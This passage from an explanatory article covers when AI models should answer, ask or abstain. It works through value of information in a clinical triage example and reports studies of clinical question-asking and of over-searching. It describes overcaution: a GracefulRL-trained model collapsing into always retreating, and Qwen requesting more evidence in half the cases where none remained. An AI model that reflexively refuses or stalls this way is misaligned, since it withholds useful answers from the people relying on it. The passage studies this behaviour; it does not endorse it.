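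GracefulRL can still collapse into retreating every time. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, this happened when it learned from 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64. Arora and colleagues haven't tested it on coding agents or other long tasks.

### When is a question worth asking?

Falling back is wasteful if one more fact would settle the matter. Decision theory compares the expected loss of the best choice now with the expected loss after a reply:

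gain = lowest expected loss now − average, over the possible replies, of the lowest expected loss after that reply.

The model should ask a question when this gain, the value of information, outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include the time it takes the patient and any harm from delay.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and referring a patient to a doctor has a loss of 0.2. The clinic's model gives disease A a 70% chance and disease B a 30% chance. Answering "A" has an expected loss of 0.3, so without more information the model should refer the patient, at a loss of 0.2. It could first ask whether the patient has a fever:

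| Reply | Chance of this reply | Chance of disease A afterwards | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 60% | 95% | Answer "A" | 0.05 |
| No fever | 40% | 32.5% | Refer | 0.20 |

The average loss after asking is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11. The gain is 0.2 − 0.11 = 0.09, so the question is worthwhile if the burden of asking it is less than that of 0.09 errors. If another question would move the chance of disease A only to 75% or 60%, the model would refer the patient after either reply. That question alone would not reduce the average loss, even though it changes the probabilities. Two such questions may still be useful together, but a rule that evaluates only the next question will miss this.

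### Asking for clinical evidence

Yang and Wu tested whether models choose sensibly between diagnosing, asking and deferring to a clinician. They presented 50 synthetic patients at four levels of evidence (25%, 50%, 75% and all of it), which gave 200 clinical states. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra received the same evidence without being told how much remained hidden. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states.

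With all the evidence revealed, Qwen still requested more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests could gain nothing in this test, but Qwen had no way to detect that, and in a real consultation a patient might have had more to tell. The difference between the models is better evidence of how much certainty each requires before making a diagnosis. Yang and Wu had no correct action for each state to compare against, so they couldn't determine which model's threshold was best.

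They also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions. In 105 states where it asked and evidence remained, they compared the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same patient's record.

| After the extra evidence | Chosen item | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct among the diagnoses made | 64.8% | 66.7% |

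Qwen made 11 more diagnoses across the 105 states with the chosen evidence, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. Yang and Wu call this inconclusive because the difference was just short of statistical significance in one test and just past it in another. There were 6 more correct diagnoses and 5 more wrong ones, and the increase in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance. If a wrong diagnosis is much worse than a referral, the additional correct diagnoses don't make up for the additional wrong ones.

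Giving Qwen the option to ask didn't improve its decisions overall either. The share of states it diagnosed correctly was 13.5 percentage points lower than for a version that could only diagnose or abstain, while the share it diagnosed wrongly changed by just 1 point. Part of the loss comes from the test's rules, which allowed only one question and left a request unresolved if no evidence remained.

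### Searching for answers that do not exist

A model with a search tool can also look for missing evidence itself. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search. Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%.

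More than half of that reduction comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one rose slightly. Searching therefore does only modest harm to most of these models, and all of them gain a lot from it on answerable questions.

The extra cost of search is clearer. Xie and colleagues add up the text a model reads and writes and a charge for each search, then divide by the number of correct responses, including appropriate abstentions. Search doubled the average cost per correct response. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini make more searches, the first one helped most and accuracy levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising and abstention kept getting worse. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest had a similar but very small effect, with accuracy on answerable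 questions rising by 0.5 points and correct abstention falling by 1.2.

Searching can help a model recognize that a question is unanswerable. If someone asks how many eggs tigers lay, a page on how tigers reproduce can show that the premise is false, and the models abstained more when the search results contained evidence against an answer. But when questions were missing details, the models abstained on only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a search can find both Tbilisi and Atlanta, but only the user can tell the model whether they mean the country or the American state.
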